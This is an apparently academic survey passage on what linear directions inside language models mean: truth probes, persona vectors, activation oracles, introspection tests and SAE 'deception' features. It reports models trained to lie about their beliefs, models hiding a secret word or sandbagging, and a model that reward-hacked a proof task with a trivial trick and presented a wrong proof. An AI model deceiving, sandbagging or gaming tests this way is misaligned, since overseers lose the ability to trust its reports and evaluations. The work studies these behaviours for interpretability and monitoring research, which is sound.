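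*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compared probes for different question-answering tasks. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and the probes transferred only between tasks whose directions were similar. The paper presents this as evidence against a universal geometry of truth. But a cosine similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so similarities below 0.5 can still be well above chance. A single direction can also work for two tasks even when the probes for those tasks differ.

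*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that in Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four but failed on sycophantic lies, which a model tells to please its user. A probe trained on all the data did well on all of them. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) had a similar result with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA did little better than chance on three other datasets, and sometimes worse. Training on several datasets improved transfer by 23 to 42 percentage points in three larger models, but hardly at all in the GPT-2 family.

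A direction trained on several subjects together can separate true from false statements in all of them even if the model represents truth separately for each subject. Suppose true and false statements about cities have the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while those about animals have (0, 1) and (0, −1). The direction (0.71, 0.71) scores every true statement at 0.71 and every false one at −0.71. To show that the model has a general truth direction, we need evidence that the direction also works on subjects left out of its training, or that later layers use it.

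The narrower probes' failure on sycophantic lies is evidence against interpreting their directions as *true*, since a false statement should score low whatever the motive for making it. We would expect this failure if a high value meant that a rater would approve. However, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that the probes transferred to sycophantic lies much better in base models. These models have not been trained on people's preferences, so their direction is unlikely to represent a rater's approval. Preference training may have changed how the model represents sycophantic lies without changing what the direction means.

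Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to say the opposite of what they believed, and checked their beliefs by reading their written reasoning. Probes that had detected lies that a prompt asked for did much worse on these models. Only another model that read the written reasoning remained reliable, with 82% accuracy, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning. If the probes had found what the models took to be true, their accuracy shouldn't have depended so much on whether a lie came from a prompt or from training.

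### Directions that reverse during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) followed a truth direction through single conversations with Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe on correct and incorrect answers to questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?". They then told the model that it was opposite day, so it should give the opposite of the real answer. After a few exchanges, the probe scored incorrect answers higher than correct ones. The direction seemed to represent the answer the situation called for, which is usually the true one.

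So they trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, using the correct answers as labels for both. They then gave the model a conversation, written by another model, in which a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and finally claims to be a god. The new direction still separated correct from incorrect answers to general science questions, but it ranked the incorrect answers higher on questions about chakras. The model's own answers changed in the same way, with accuracy falling from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on the general ones.

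A conversation about whether the model was conscious had a similar effect. When Lampinen and colleagues replayed an argument between two copies of a model, one of which claimed to be conscious, the scores switched back and forth as the speaker changed. The scores changed much less with science-fiction stories that a user had requested.

If the direction means *true*, the model's beliefs about chakras must have changed, and they must have changed again with each turn of the argument. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs have to be, but neither conversation gave the model much evidence for changing them. Lampinen and colleagues think it more likely that the model was playing a role. The meaning *what this speaker takes to be true* fits the results better. A speaker who believes in chakras can still know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum, and a speaker can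 write a story on request without believing it.

What a speaker takes to be true differs slightly from what the speaker would assert, because a person playing opposite day asserts things they take to be false. The first probe fits what the speaker would assert, and the second fits what the speaker takes to be true. But the second fits the game only because the researchers trained it to. Both directions came from one model and would have received the same label, and the choice of training prompts determined which content fitted better.

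Lampinen and colleagues tested few conversations, and they measured activations after the answer was in the text, so they couldn't show that the model used these directions. They did steer the model with another direction, taken from just before the answer, which normally made "yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, it made "no" more likely on the chakra questions, but it had its usual effect after the conversation about consciousness. No simple content predicts both effects, so we have to say either that the direction's content refers to the context or that the later layers used the same content differently.

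### Is truth the more natural category?

If *true* and a compound content such as *true and expressed in the style of Wikipedia* fit equally well, naturalness favours *true*, because the compound adds a condition and is therefore more complex. Truth also seems more natural than a rater's approval, but that may not be enough to settle which of the two the direction represents.

But *widely believed* isn't *true* with something added, and it isn't obvious that truth is natural in Lewis's sense. "Paris is in France" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four" are both true, but they share no physical property that false statements lack. Deflationist philosophers deny that truth is a substantial property and hold that calling a statement true does little more than repeat it. No one can say whether *true* or *widely believed* is further from physics, and the same goes for *sycophancy* and *refusal*.

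Truth might still be natural for the model. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to occur with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The network first memorised individual facts. Much later, it began to separate true from false statements along a line, which helped it predict the text that followed. They found signs of the same pattern in pretrained language models.

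A model might represent truth without any reward for honesty, because someone who has made one error is likely to make another, so detecting errors helps the model predict text. However, this explanation supports the view that the direction represents something about the speaker, such as what they believe, as much as the view that it represents truth. When a speaker is wrong only about chakras, for example, a model predicts the text better by tracking the speaker's beliefs than by tracking the facts.

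The chakras conversation also resembles the earlier comparison of *green* and *grue* by Yang and colleagues' measure of linearity. Changing an incorrect answer about chakras to a correct one moves the activation along the direction, but it moves one way when the prompt is empty and the other way after the conversation. Changing an answer the speaker rejects to one the speaker accepts moves it the same way in both cases. So on these questions, *true* behaves like *grue*, and the content that mentions a speaker behaves like *green*.

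### Experiments that would separate the contents

The activation criterion can't distinguish the four contents unless the statements include some on which those contents differ. Each of the three tests in the table separates one rival content from the other three. In these tests, the person who receives the reply is also the rater, and the zoologist and the historian are honest.

| What a high value means | "Bats are blind", in a zoologist's reply to another zoologist | "The earth is round", in a flat-earther's reply to an astronomer | "Canberra is older than Sydney", in a historian's reply to someone who believes it |
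|---|---|---|---|
| *true* | low | high | low |
| *widely believed* | high | high | low |
| *this speaker would assert it* | low | low | low |
| *a rater would approve of it* | low | high | high |

Lampinen and colleagues' conversations resemble the second test, and their results favour the speaker reading over *true*. The sycophantic lies resemble the third, and give some support to the approval reading in chat models. The closest experiment to the first test is by Farquhar and colleagues, who used TruthfulQA and Chinchilla. Unsupervised probes did poorly with an ordinary prompt, and better when the prompt introduced a professor who avoids common myths. They also did better when the researchers kept the instructions but removed the professor, so the improvement didn't require a named speaker. Since the researchers trained new probes for each prompt, we can't tell whether the scores along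 one direction changed or the probes found different directions.

Charity depends on the same tests. If a direction scored high on "Bats are blind", an interpreter who counted true beliefs would take it to mean *widely believed*, because the model would then be right about what people think. An interpreter who looked for reasonable beliefs would make the same choice if the model had been trained on many corrections of the myth, since it would have had good evidence that bats can see.

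We can apply the behavioural criterion by varying the question, as Zhao and colleagues did for harmfulness and refusal. Take "Bats are blind", which is false but widely believed. We ask the model whether the statement is true and whether most people believe it. Without steering, it should answer "no" and "yes". If the direction means *true*, adding it should change the first answer to "yes", while subtracting it should change neither. If it means *widely believed*, adding it should change neither answer, while subtracting it should change the second to "no". Each meaning predicts only one of these changes, whereas a general tendency to say "yes" or "no" would produce both, so we wouldn't mistake it for either meaning.

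To test naturalness, we could compute a direction for each of the four contents, as for *harmful* and its rival, and see which directions still work on subjects left out of the training. The model may well have a good direction for each. If so, a direction whose activations and effects follow popular belief wouldn't have the content *true* just because truth is more natural.

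## Can the model say what its own directions mean?

The tests described so far compare meanings that someone has already thought of, so if the right meaning isn't among them, the tests can only pick out the best of the wrong ones. A language model can write English, so perhaps it could propose a meaning itself. In automated labelling, the labelling model is given only texts that activate a direction. The methods in this section instead give a model the direction itself, or responses that the direction produced.

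### Asking a steered model

The simplest method is to steer a model with a direction and ask it to describe its own state. Persona vectors suit this method because they are supposed to represent character traits such as evil. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a researcher needs only a description of the trait to make one. For evil, the model answers a set of questions twice, once when prompted to be evil and once normally, and the vector is the difference between its mean activations in the two cases. Developers can use the vector to monitor or suppress the trait.

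An informal study published online followed this procedure with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. The experimenters made vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. When they steered with the evil vector, another language model rated the responses 92.89 out of 100 for evil on average. They then asked the steered model to describe itself and to write an instruction that would produce its current behaviour. The replies were fairly evil and somewhat incoherent.

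Such replies add little to what we already knew, because a model that answers every question like a villain will also answer questions about itself that way, whether or not it has any access to its own state.

### A new word for a concept

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to ask a model about a concept without steering it during the conversation. The researchers add a new word to the model's vocabulary and train only that word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input.

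For seven simple concepts, the researchers trained new words in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on 700 questions. Each question ended with a request for the kind of answer the new word stood for. It came with one response that showed the concept, such as a one-sentence answer, and another in Gemma's usual style. Training adjusted the word's embedding to make the first response more probable and the second less so.

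The researchers then ask the model what the word means. They had trained one new word on wrong answers, without ever giving Gemma a description of it. Gemma described answers of that kind as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

To check a description, they put it in the prompt in place of the word and measure how much of the original change in behaviour it reproduces:

score = (result with the description − usual result) / (result in the training data − usual result).

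Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for the one-sentence word averaged 1.2. A description that reduces the average to 15.8 sentences therefore scores (15.8 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9), or 65%.

The description that had this effect was the single word "lack", which Gemma had listed as a synonym for the new word. "Give me a lack answer" also reduced the median answer of a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4, although it isn't a request for brevity in English. Hewitt and colleagues call words like this machine-only synonyms.

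Across the seven concepts, the new words scored 92% on average. Longer descriptions, which Gemini compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, scored 83%, and the best single synonyms scored 39%. So the longer descriptions usually work well as instructions, but an instruction can work well without being an accurate description. The one for wrong answers scored 127%, meaning it produced answers even more wrong than the training data. Its instructions included replying with a random word or string of characters, which guarantees a wrong answer even though few wrong answers are random strings.

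Another word was learned from answers that overused "like", and its description scored 32%. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini based the description on how often Gemma wrote "like" in the questionnaire, rather than on what Gemma wrote about the word's meaning. If so, the supposed self-report showed the behaviour again rather than describing it.

### Evil or dread?

These words came from collections of text, not from directions. The Qwen experimenters trained a word for the evil vector on responses they had produced by steering with it. For comparison, they trained another word on the evil responses they had used to compute the vector.

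Qwen described the comparison word as evil, as expected. When the experimenters asked about the other word in many ways, Qwen gave answers that a language model summarised as describing masochistic existential dread, with evil secondary. Yet when asked to use this word, Qwen wrote responses that still scored 80.21 for evil.

The experimenters also ran each set of responses through the unsteered model and projected its activations onto the evil vector. The responses written with the dread word projected more than two standard deviations further than the steered responses.

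They then tested *dread* by prompting the unsteered model to be dreadful but not evil. Asked how to become powerful, for example, it described the pursuit of power as a grim mirage. These responses projected about as far on the vector as the steered ones, but scored only 18.71 for evil. The sycophancy vector gave a similar but weaker result. Qwen described the word for that vector mainly as warmth, and warm responses without sycophancy also projected strongly on it.

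| Responses | Score for the trait | Projection on the trait's vector |
|---|---|---|
| Steered with the evil vector | 92.89 | high |
| Written with the word learned from those responses | 80.21 | higher |
| Prompted to be dreadful but not evil | 18.71 | high |
| Steered with the sycophancy vector | 89.13 | high |
| Prompted to be warm but not sycophantic | 55.37 | high |

This can happen because a difference of means includes everything that differs between the two sets of text. Suppose evil adds (3, 0) to an activation and gloom adds (0, 4). If all the evil examples are also gloomy, the difference is (3, 4) and the unit direction is (0.6, 0.8). A gloomy but harmless response then has a projection of 3.2, and a cheerful but evil one 1.8. A monitor with a threshold of 3 would flag the gloomy response and miss the evil one.

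The experimenters conclude that the vector is better explained as dread, which leads to evil when the model expresses it freely. Their results support the weaker claim that the vector isn't only about evil. Responses prompted to be evil but not dreadful projected almost as far onto the vector as those prompted to be dreadful but not evil, which the experimenters call mild evidence. A meaning that includes both, such as *talking like a film villain*, seems to fit at least as well as *dread*.

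One reader of the study similarly objected that someone who talked like the original evil responses would strike us as dramatic rather than evil, because evil people mostly talk like everyone else. In that case the vector may represent its training data accurately, and the mistake was to label the data "evil". Another reader suggested that the sycophancy result wasn't a mistake either, since steering a model towards love had made it more sycophantic in other research. The behaviour developers call sycophancy may be closer to excessive warmth than to calculated flattery. Qwen's synonyms for the sycophancy word included "smitten" and "head-over-heels".

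A third reader doubted how much we can learn from a single projection, and noted that it is hard to train a new word that the model will describe faithfully. The comparison word partly answers the second point, because it was trained the same way and the model described it as expected. But steering can disrupt a model as well as convey a concept, so the dread could come from the disruption.

The experimenters repeated the main comparisons with different random starting points, traits and steering strengths, but they give several caveats. They used one detailed prompt for the dreadful responses and five simpler ones for the original evil responses, so the exact projections aren't comparable. Qwen often treated a new word as a typing error unless they wrote the opening of its reply. They can't explain why dread appeared only when they trained on steered responses. The hallucination vector fitted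 the pattern less well. Qwen described its word as mysticism, but mystical responses still scored high for hallucination, perhaps because the judging model gave high scores to answers that corrected a falsehood and then playfully imagined that it was true. The study was informal and tested one small model, with another language model as the judge.

Even so, Qwen's description was useful because it suggested *dread*, which nobody had proposed before. The experimenters could then test that interpretation by prompting for dread without evil, which doesn't require us to trust the description.

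### A copy trained to answer questions

Another approach is to train a copy of the model to take activations as input. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such copies of four models. A researcher gives the copy, or oracle, one or more activations from the original model and asks it a question about them in English.

The prompt contains a placeholder for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers change the activation h at the placeholder to

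h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where v is the activation they want to ask about and ‖ ‖ means length. If h is (3, 4, 0) and v is (0, 0, 2), the result is (3, 4, 5). Replacing v with (0, 0, 20) would give the same result, so the oracle learns the direction of the activation but not its strength. This is a loss if we are asking about an activation, but not if we are asking about a direction.

Karvonen and colleagues used about a million training examples of three kinds:

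- Questions about instructions the original model had received, such as what tone it should adopt.
- Yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive.
- Requests to predict the words before or after the place the activations came from.

The researchers could check all the answers because they had the original texts. They then tested the oracles on information that wasn't in any text. One test used models trained to conceal information, such as a word that a model hinted at but never wrote. The oracle identified the secret word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internal activity. In another test, the researchers trained models on facts about 100 invented people, gave the models only a person's name, and asked the oracle for details such as that person's favourite food or sport. Oracles for the open models were right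 about 14% of the time, up from about 5% without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time.

The test closest to labelling a direction used models retrained to give bad advice. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from the retrained model's on the same harmless prompt and gave the oracle the difference. The oracle had not been trained on such differences, but an automated investigator could typically use its descriptions to identify the subject of the bad advice, such as risky investments. This worked about as well as an earlier method that needed tuning for each task.

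A correct answer doesn't always show that the oracle read the relevant information from the activation, because it may have reconstructed the original text and answered as any reader would. For example, given an activation from the end of "The capital of France is", an oracle could recover the words and answer "Paris", even if the original model was about to write "Lyon". In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to discourage this by dividing the original model's written reasoning in two and training the oracle to answer questions about the second part from activations in the first. Another language model wrote the questions to be hard to answer from the words of the first part alone. Together with other changes, this raised the average score on their tests, adjusted for guessing, from 0.244 to 0.435.

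Their oracles still often make things up. One remedy is to ask the same question several times and keep an answer only if most attempts agree on it. On the secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues required at least eight of ten attempts to agree, they kept answers for 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of those answers were right.

An oracle can also have the opposite problem, where its answer leaves out information it has. When asked whether a model was being sycophantic, the original oracle was right only half the time, because it tended to answer "no" to everything. But if we pick one sycophantic case and one other case at random, its probability of "yes" relative to "no" is higher for the sycophantic case 83% of the time.

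### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

An oracle can only train on questions whose answers someone knows, a restriction that natural language autoencoders avoid. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two copies of the model. The verbaliser turns an activation into a few paragraphs of English, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both copies for making the reconstructed activation close to the original.

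The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean).

If the error is 0.3 and the distance is 1, the reconstruction explains 70% of the variance. Both copies first learn from summaries of texts by Claude Opus 4.5, which brings the explained variance to 30–40%. The main training raises it to 60–80%.

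This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true. If the verbaliser wrote "false" for every activation that represents *true*, and the reconstructor turned "false" back into an activation that represents *true*, the reconstructions would be just as good. This is the same swap as in the two-value network, but between two programs. The initial summaries and a penalty for moving too far from that starting point make such a code unlikely, but the reconstruction score alone doesn't rule it out.

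Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked the descriptions in other ways. In five tests on information they expected to find in an activation, such as a user's occupation, accuracy generally improved with training, though on one test it rose only from 83% to 86%. Rewording the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected the reconstructions. This is evidence against a code hidden in the choice of words, but not against the swap of *true* and *false*, which a good translation would preserve.

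They also checked whether the descriptions matched what the activations cause. In one case, a system prompt told Claude Opus 4.6 that even numbers were rewarded, and a user asked it for an odd one. It usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers took the verbaliser's description of an activation from the system prompt, changed "reward" to "penalty", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They used the difference between the two results as a direction. When they added it at the same place, Claude gave odd numbers more often, and a random direction had less effect. The edit replaced only words about reward, so the direction couldn't have worked simply by making the new word more likely. But Claude's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

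Here the researchers started with words and made a direction from them. Otherwise, an autoencoder's descriptions cover whole activations, which contain many features at once, so labelling a single direction would take a further step.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about a text's general theme were true more often than specific claims, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could establish this only for claims about the text, which they could check against the text itself. They have no such check for claims about what the model believes.

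### Injecting a known concept

We can test self-reports more strictly by putting a known concept into the model and asking about it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic first published such experiments in October 2025. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, he sets four conditions for a self-report to count as introspection:

- **Accuracy.** The report is true.
- **Grounding.** It depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report.
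- **Internality.** The model doesn't work it out by reading what it has already written.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model represents the fact that it is in that state before reporting it, rather than just putting the state into words.

The last condition excludes cases like this one. We steer a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It begins with "I am thinking about", an ordinary way to start an answer, and the steering then makes "love" the most likely next word. The sentence is true, but the model didn't produce it by detecting its own state.

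Lindsey made directions for 50 words by taking the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about [word]" and subtracting the average for other words. He told the model that he might inject a thought, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought. Injections didn't make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no".

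Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of coherent trials but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. Llama's figures were 4% to 32% and 1% to 13%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none.

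Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", whatever the concept was. If the model had partial access to the concept, we would expect more guesses to be related to it. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. When they name the right concept, it is because the steering makes them talk about it, as in the "love" example.

Two further results support this. Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into its reply, while the right ones took up to 43 words on average, as if the steering needed time to overcome the default guess. When the researchers steered only while Qwen was processing the prompt, it detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less when the injections were in the later layers.

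Stopping the steering made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned concepts injected in the earlier layers. The injection may have left lasting traces that pushed the model towards the word, or the model may have had some access to the concept after all. Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a similar result. After the steering stopped, a model still had information about which concept from a list they had injected. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the information could persist without the model recognising it as part of its own state.

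The evidence that models can detect injected thoughts is also weaker than the absence of false alarms suggests. At one setting, Qwen under steering claimed in 29% of coherent trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect an injected thought more often than it made either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald still think there is some introspection. But at many other layers, the models were as likely to report an injection in another model as in themselves.

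### When is a report more than an effect?

On the behavioural criterion, a self-report is evidence of what a direction means even if it is only an effect of that direction. If steering makes a model describe itself as full of dread, that is evidence that the direction means *dread*, but no stronger than if the model had written a story full of dread. To be stronger evidence, the report would have to depend on the direction's content in a way that a push towards certain words can't explain.

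The comparison of harmfulness and refusal suggests how to test this. Suppose we inject the direction for bread and stop steering before the reply. We then ask whether the thought concerns something people eat, and in another trial whether it concerns the weather, rather than asking what it is about. A direction that only promotes the word "bread" would not explain a "yes" to the first question and a "no" to the second. If the model answered both kinds of question correctly for many concepts, it would be using the content of the injection to answer, whether or not we call this introspection.

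However, these tests only work with directions we already understand, and we want self-reports mainly for those we don't. When Lindsey injected random directions and the opposites of his concept directions, Claude sometimes reported thoughts about mirrors, water or Pennsylvania. Nobody knows what these directions mean, if they mean anything, so nobody can check the reports, though Lindsey suspects that the model made them up. The model's success with "bread" doesn't show that we could trust it about a direction with no English name.

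People's accounts of their own minds aren't always reliable either. Lederman and Mahowald compare their results with a 1977 theory by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that people often invent explanations for what goes on in their minds. We don't usually accept such an explanation just because it is the person's own.

A report from the model can't by itself settle whether a direction means *true* or *false*, even though the model answers in English, where the two words have different meanings. Suppose we set the variable in the two-value network to 1 and the model reports that it takes the statement to be true. On the obvious interpretation, 1 means *true* and the report is correct. On the swapped interpretation, 1 means *false*, and the layers that produce the report turn *false* into the word "true", just as the layers that answer questions turn it into "yes". The report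 fits both interpretations, and to prefer the first we again have to assume that the model is mostly right, this time about itself.

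## When do the criteria conflict, and which should give way?

If a direction is active on passages about horses, makes a model write about horses when amplified, and is rarely active without a horse in the text, its content is *horse* by every criterion. The criteria conflict only under certain conditions, each of which researchers can test for.

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Two properties that coincided in training come apart | Find inputs with only one of them, and compare what the activations follow with what the effects follow. |
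| The model's category has no human equivalent | See whether every English label that fits the old texts fails on new ones. |
| Role-play or training shapes the outputs | Keep the facts fixed, change the speaker or the instructions, and see whether the outputs change. |
| One direction carries several contents | Add the direction for one later part of the network at a time, and see whether the parts respond differently. |
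| A backup pathway hides the direction's effect | Ablate the direction alone, then together with others that carry the same information. |
| The model is in error | Find an active case without the supposed property, and see whether the model goes on as if the property were there. |

A backup pathway can make ablation and steering disagree. Suppose a network stores a positive number x along two directions at right angles, and its output is the larger of the two values. If x is 3, the activation is (3, 3). Ablating the first direction leaves (0, 3) and the output is still 3, so the direction seems to do nothing. But steering the original activation by adding 2 along that direction gives (5, 3) and an output of 5. Only ablating both directions reduces the output to 0 and shows that the network relies on them.

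A model's error can look like evidence that a direction means something else. When a "harmful" direction is active on the question about killing a frozen program, we can't tell from the activation alone whether the model misjudged the question or the direction means *violent wording*, so we have to look at what the model does next. If it also says the question is harmful and warns the user about the victim, it has probably misjudged the question.

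### Deception features and claims to be conscious

Several of these conditions may hold in an experiment on whether models lie about being conscious. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, told models to focus on their own focus, keep feeding their output back into their input, and avoid abstract, third-person explanations. They then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if there was any. Seven commercial models described an experience in 66% to 100% of trials. Except for Claude 4 Opus, the models almost never did so after control prompts about Roman history or the concept of consciousness, or with no preliminary prompt.

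The researchers then tested whether such claims were role-play. They took six features with labels such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" from an SAE that the company Goodfire had trained on Llama 3.3 70B. After the focus prompt, they asked the model whether it was subjectively conscious and told it to answer honestly. In each trial they picked two to four of the features at random and steered with all of them, using values between −0.6 and −0.4 to suppress them or between 0.4 and 0.6 to amplify them. The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of the 50 trials with suppression and 16% of the 50 with amplification.

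When Berg and colleagues amplified features for role-play and deception, the model claimed to have experiences less often. One would expect the opposite if those claims were role-play, so they suggest that the model may be role-playing when it denies having experiences, though they don't claim that it is conscious. On the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, the model answered truthfully 44% of the time when they suppressed the same features and 20% when they amplified them, which they take as a sign that the features concern honesty in general.

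The argument depends on the label "deception", and so on where that label came from. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?*, an online post about the same model, describes Goodfire's labels as automatic, so they probably summarise the texts that activate each feature. A feature could be active whenever a text is about deception, including when an honest narrator describes a fraud, without being active when the model itself lies. Berg and colleagues report what happened when they changed the features' values, but not how active the features were when the unsteered model denied being conscious. That measurement would be much better evidence of whether the denials were deceptive.

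Some of the labels fit the effects badly. One of the six is "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature". If the feature worked as such an instruction, amplifying it should make the model hide that it is a machine. But amplification made the model more likely to deny being conscious, and in the sample denials it describes itself as a program or a machine. Some add that its words are a fabrication, or that it maintains an illusion of awareness. So amplification may have made the model talk about deception rather than deceive anyone.

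A label based only on the answers about consciousness might be *give the usual account of yourself as a machine*. That label doesn't explain the TruthfulQA scores, whereas *deceive* explains them well. But those scores compare suppression with amplification, not with the unsteered model, so amplification may have made the answers worse while suppression left the model no more honest than usual.

Charity gives different results depending on what the interpreter already believes about the model:

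| Assumption | Right about its own consciousness, features suppressed | Right about its own consciousness, features amplified | Right on TruthfulQA, suppressed | Right on TruthfulQA, amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is conscious after the focus prompt | 96% | 16% | 44% | 20% |
| The model is not conscious | 4% | 84% | 44% | 20% |

If the model's claims of experience are true, suppressing the feature makes the model more accurate in both tests, and the label *deceive* accounts for both results. If the claims are false, suppression makes the model more accurate about the world but less accurate about itself. An interpreter who counts true statements will therefore prefer *deceive* if they already think the claims are true, so the label can't then be evidence for those claims.

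The model might also sincerely but falsely believe that it is conscious, and suppressing deception would then lead it to state that false belief. Applying Lewis's principle means asking whether the model had good reason for the belief, and nobody has shown that its answer depends on any state that would be a reason.

### Trained answers and missing controls

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, prefers an explanation that Berg and colleagues mention among their limitations. A model may write about experience because people did so in its training text, without representing what it is doing as a performance. Features for role-play would then have nothing to respond to. This explains how the claims could be neither lies nor role-play, but not why suppressing the features made the claims more common. The features might also help produce the denials, perhaps because training taught the model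 to deny experience as part of playing an assistant.

Šekrst's own study supports the idea that denials come from training. She counted phrases in the training data of Pythia and of OLMo 2, another family of open models. "As an AI language model" never appeared in Pythia's general text, and appeared 0.28 times per billion tokens in the text she used to represent OLMo 2's general text. It appeared more than 2,000 times per billion tokens in the sample dialogues used to turn OLMo 2 into an assistant. The finished assistant denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to a plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines. When asked for a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 replies.

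She concludes that trained denials are no better evidence than trained affirmations. Her models have at most 1.4 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for Llama 3.3 70B. But *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), which covers 115 models, also concludes that denial depends on context rather than a stable property of the model. In such a case we shouldn't choose a direction's content by assuming either kind of answer is mostly true.

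To try to rule out the possibility that suppression simply weakens safety training, Berg and colleagues repeated the steering on requests for violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content, and scored the replies from 1 to 5. With suppression, the average scores stayed near the bottom of the scale on every topic. Amplification produced higher averages for toxic content (2.05, compared with 1.00 under suppression) and political content (1.90, compared with 1.35). The researchers don't regard this difference as systematic, and there were only 20 trials per topic. But it is roughly what one would expect if amplification encourages role-play, since a model playing a character may write things it would otherwise refuse to write.

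Another possible explanation is that suppression pushes the model towards "yes" whatever the question. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes this concern about introspection studies. Such a push can't fully explain the results here, because suppression never produced claims of experience after the control prompts. But a weak push could change the answer only after the focus prompt, if that prompt had already made "yes" and "no" about equally likely. Researchers could check by asking whether the model *lacks* experience. If suppression removes deception, a model that had claimed to be conscious should now say "no", whereas a push towards "yes" would make it say "yes" again.

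The experiment also lacks a comparison with features unrelated to deception. According to *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), Korznikov and colleagues found that random features can do about as well as trained SAEs in tests of interpretability, probing and causal editing. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* tried to recover abilities that Llama 3.3 70B was hiding. The results were mixed, and features related to deception or test awareness did only slightly better than unrelated ones.

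Suppression raises a further problem, because an SAE feature's strength can't fall below zero without steering. If a feature is already inactive, steering with −0.5 moves the activation in a direction that the feature never moves it. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) steered the same model with features for antisocial traits and found that negative steering increased narcissism. The study had only five samples per condition, but its result is a reason not to interpret suppressing deception as making the model honest.

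The original experiment has become harder to repeat because Goodfire has deprecated the online interface through which Berg and colleagues used the features, according to a February 2026 update to the company's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*.

### Desperate, or short of options?

The deception features' labels fit the texts that activate the features better than they fit the features' effects. A second case is harder, because two different contents each fit both the texts and the effects. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied representations of emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026), Claude wrote stories about 171 emotions, and the researchers derived a direction for each emotion from these stories. The arrangement of the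 directions roughly matched a standard psychological map, which places emotions by how pleasant and how intense they are.

The directions also affected what Claude did. Adding the "desperation" vector made it more likely to reward hack, which means passing a test with a trick that defeats the test's purpose. Peiris proposes that the vector may represent a situation, such as being under pressure with few options left, instead of an emotion. Stories about desperate people are mostly about people in that position, so a direction computed from the stories would pick up both the emotion and the situation. The evil vector may have picked up dread in the same way.

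Peiris finds support in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. When that model worked on a proof that couldn't succeed, the desperation vector rose during the honest attempts, fell when the model settled on a trivial trick, and rose again briefly when it doubted the trick. The hope and satisfaction vectors then rose as the model presented a wrong proof. Since the model had achieved nothing, Peiris thinks the episode is better described as a change from having no way forward to having one than as satisfaction. But people often feel relieved when they wrongly think they have solved a problem, so the episode fits either description.

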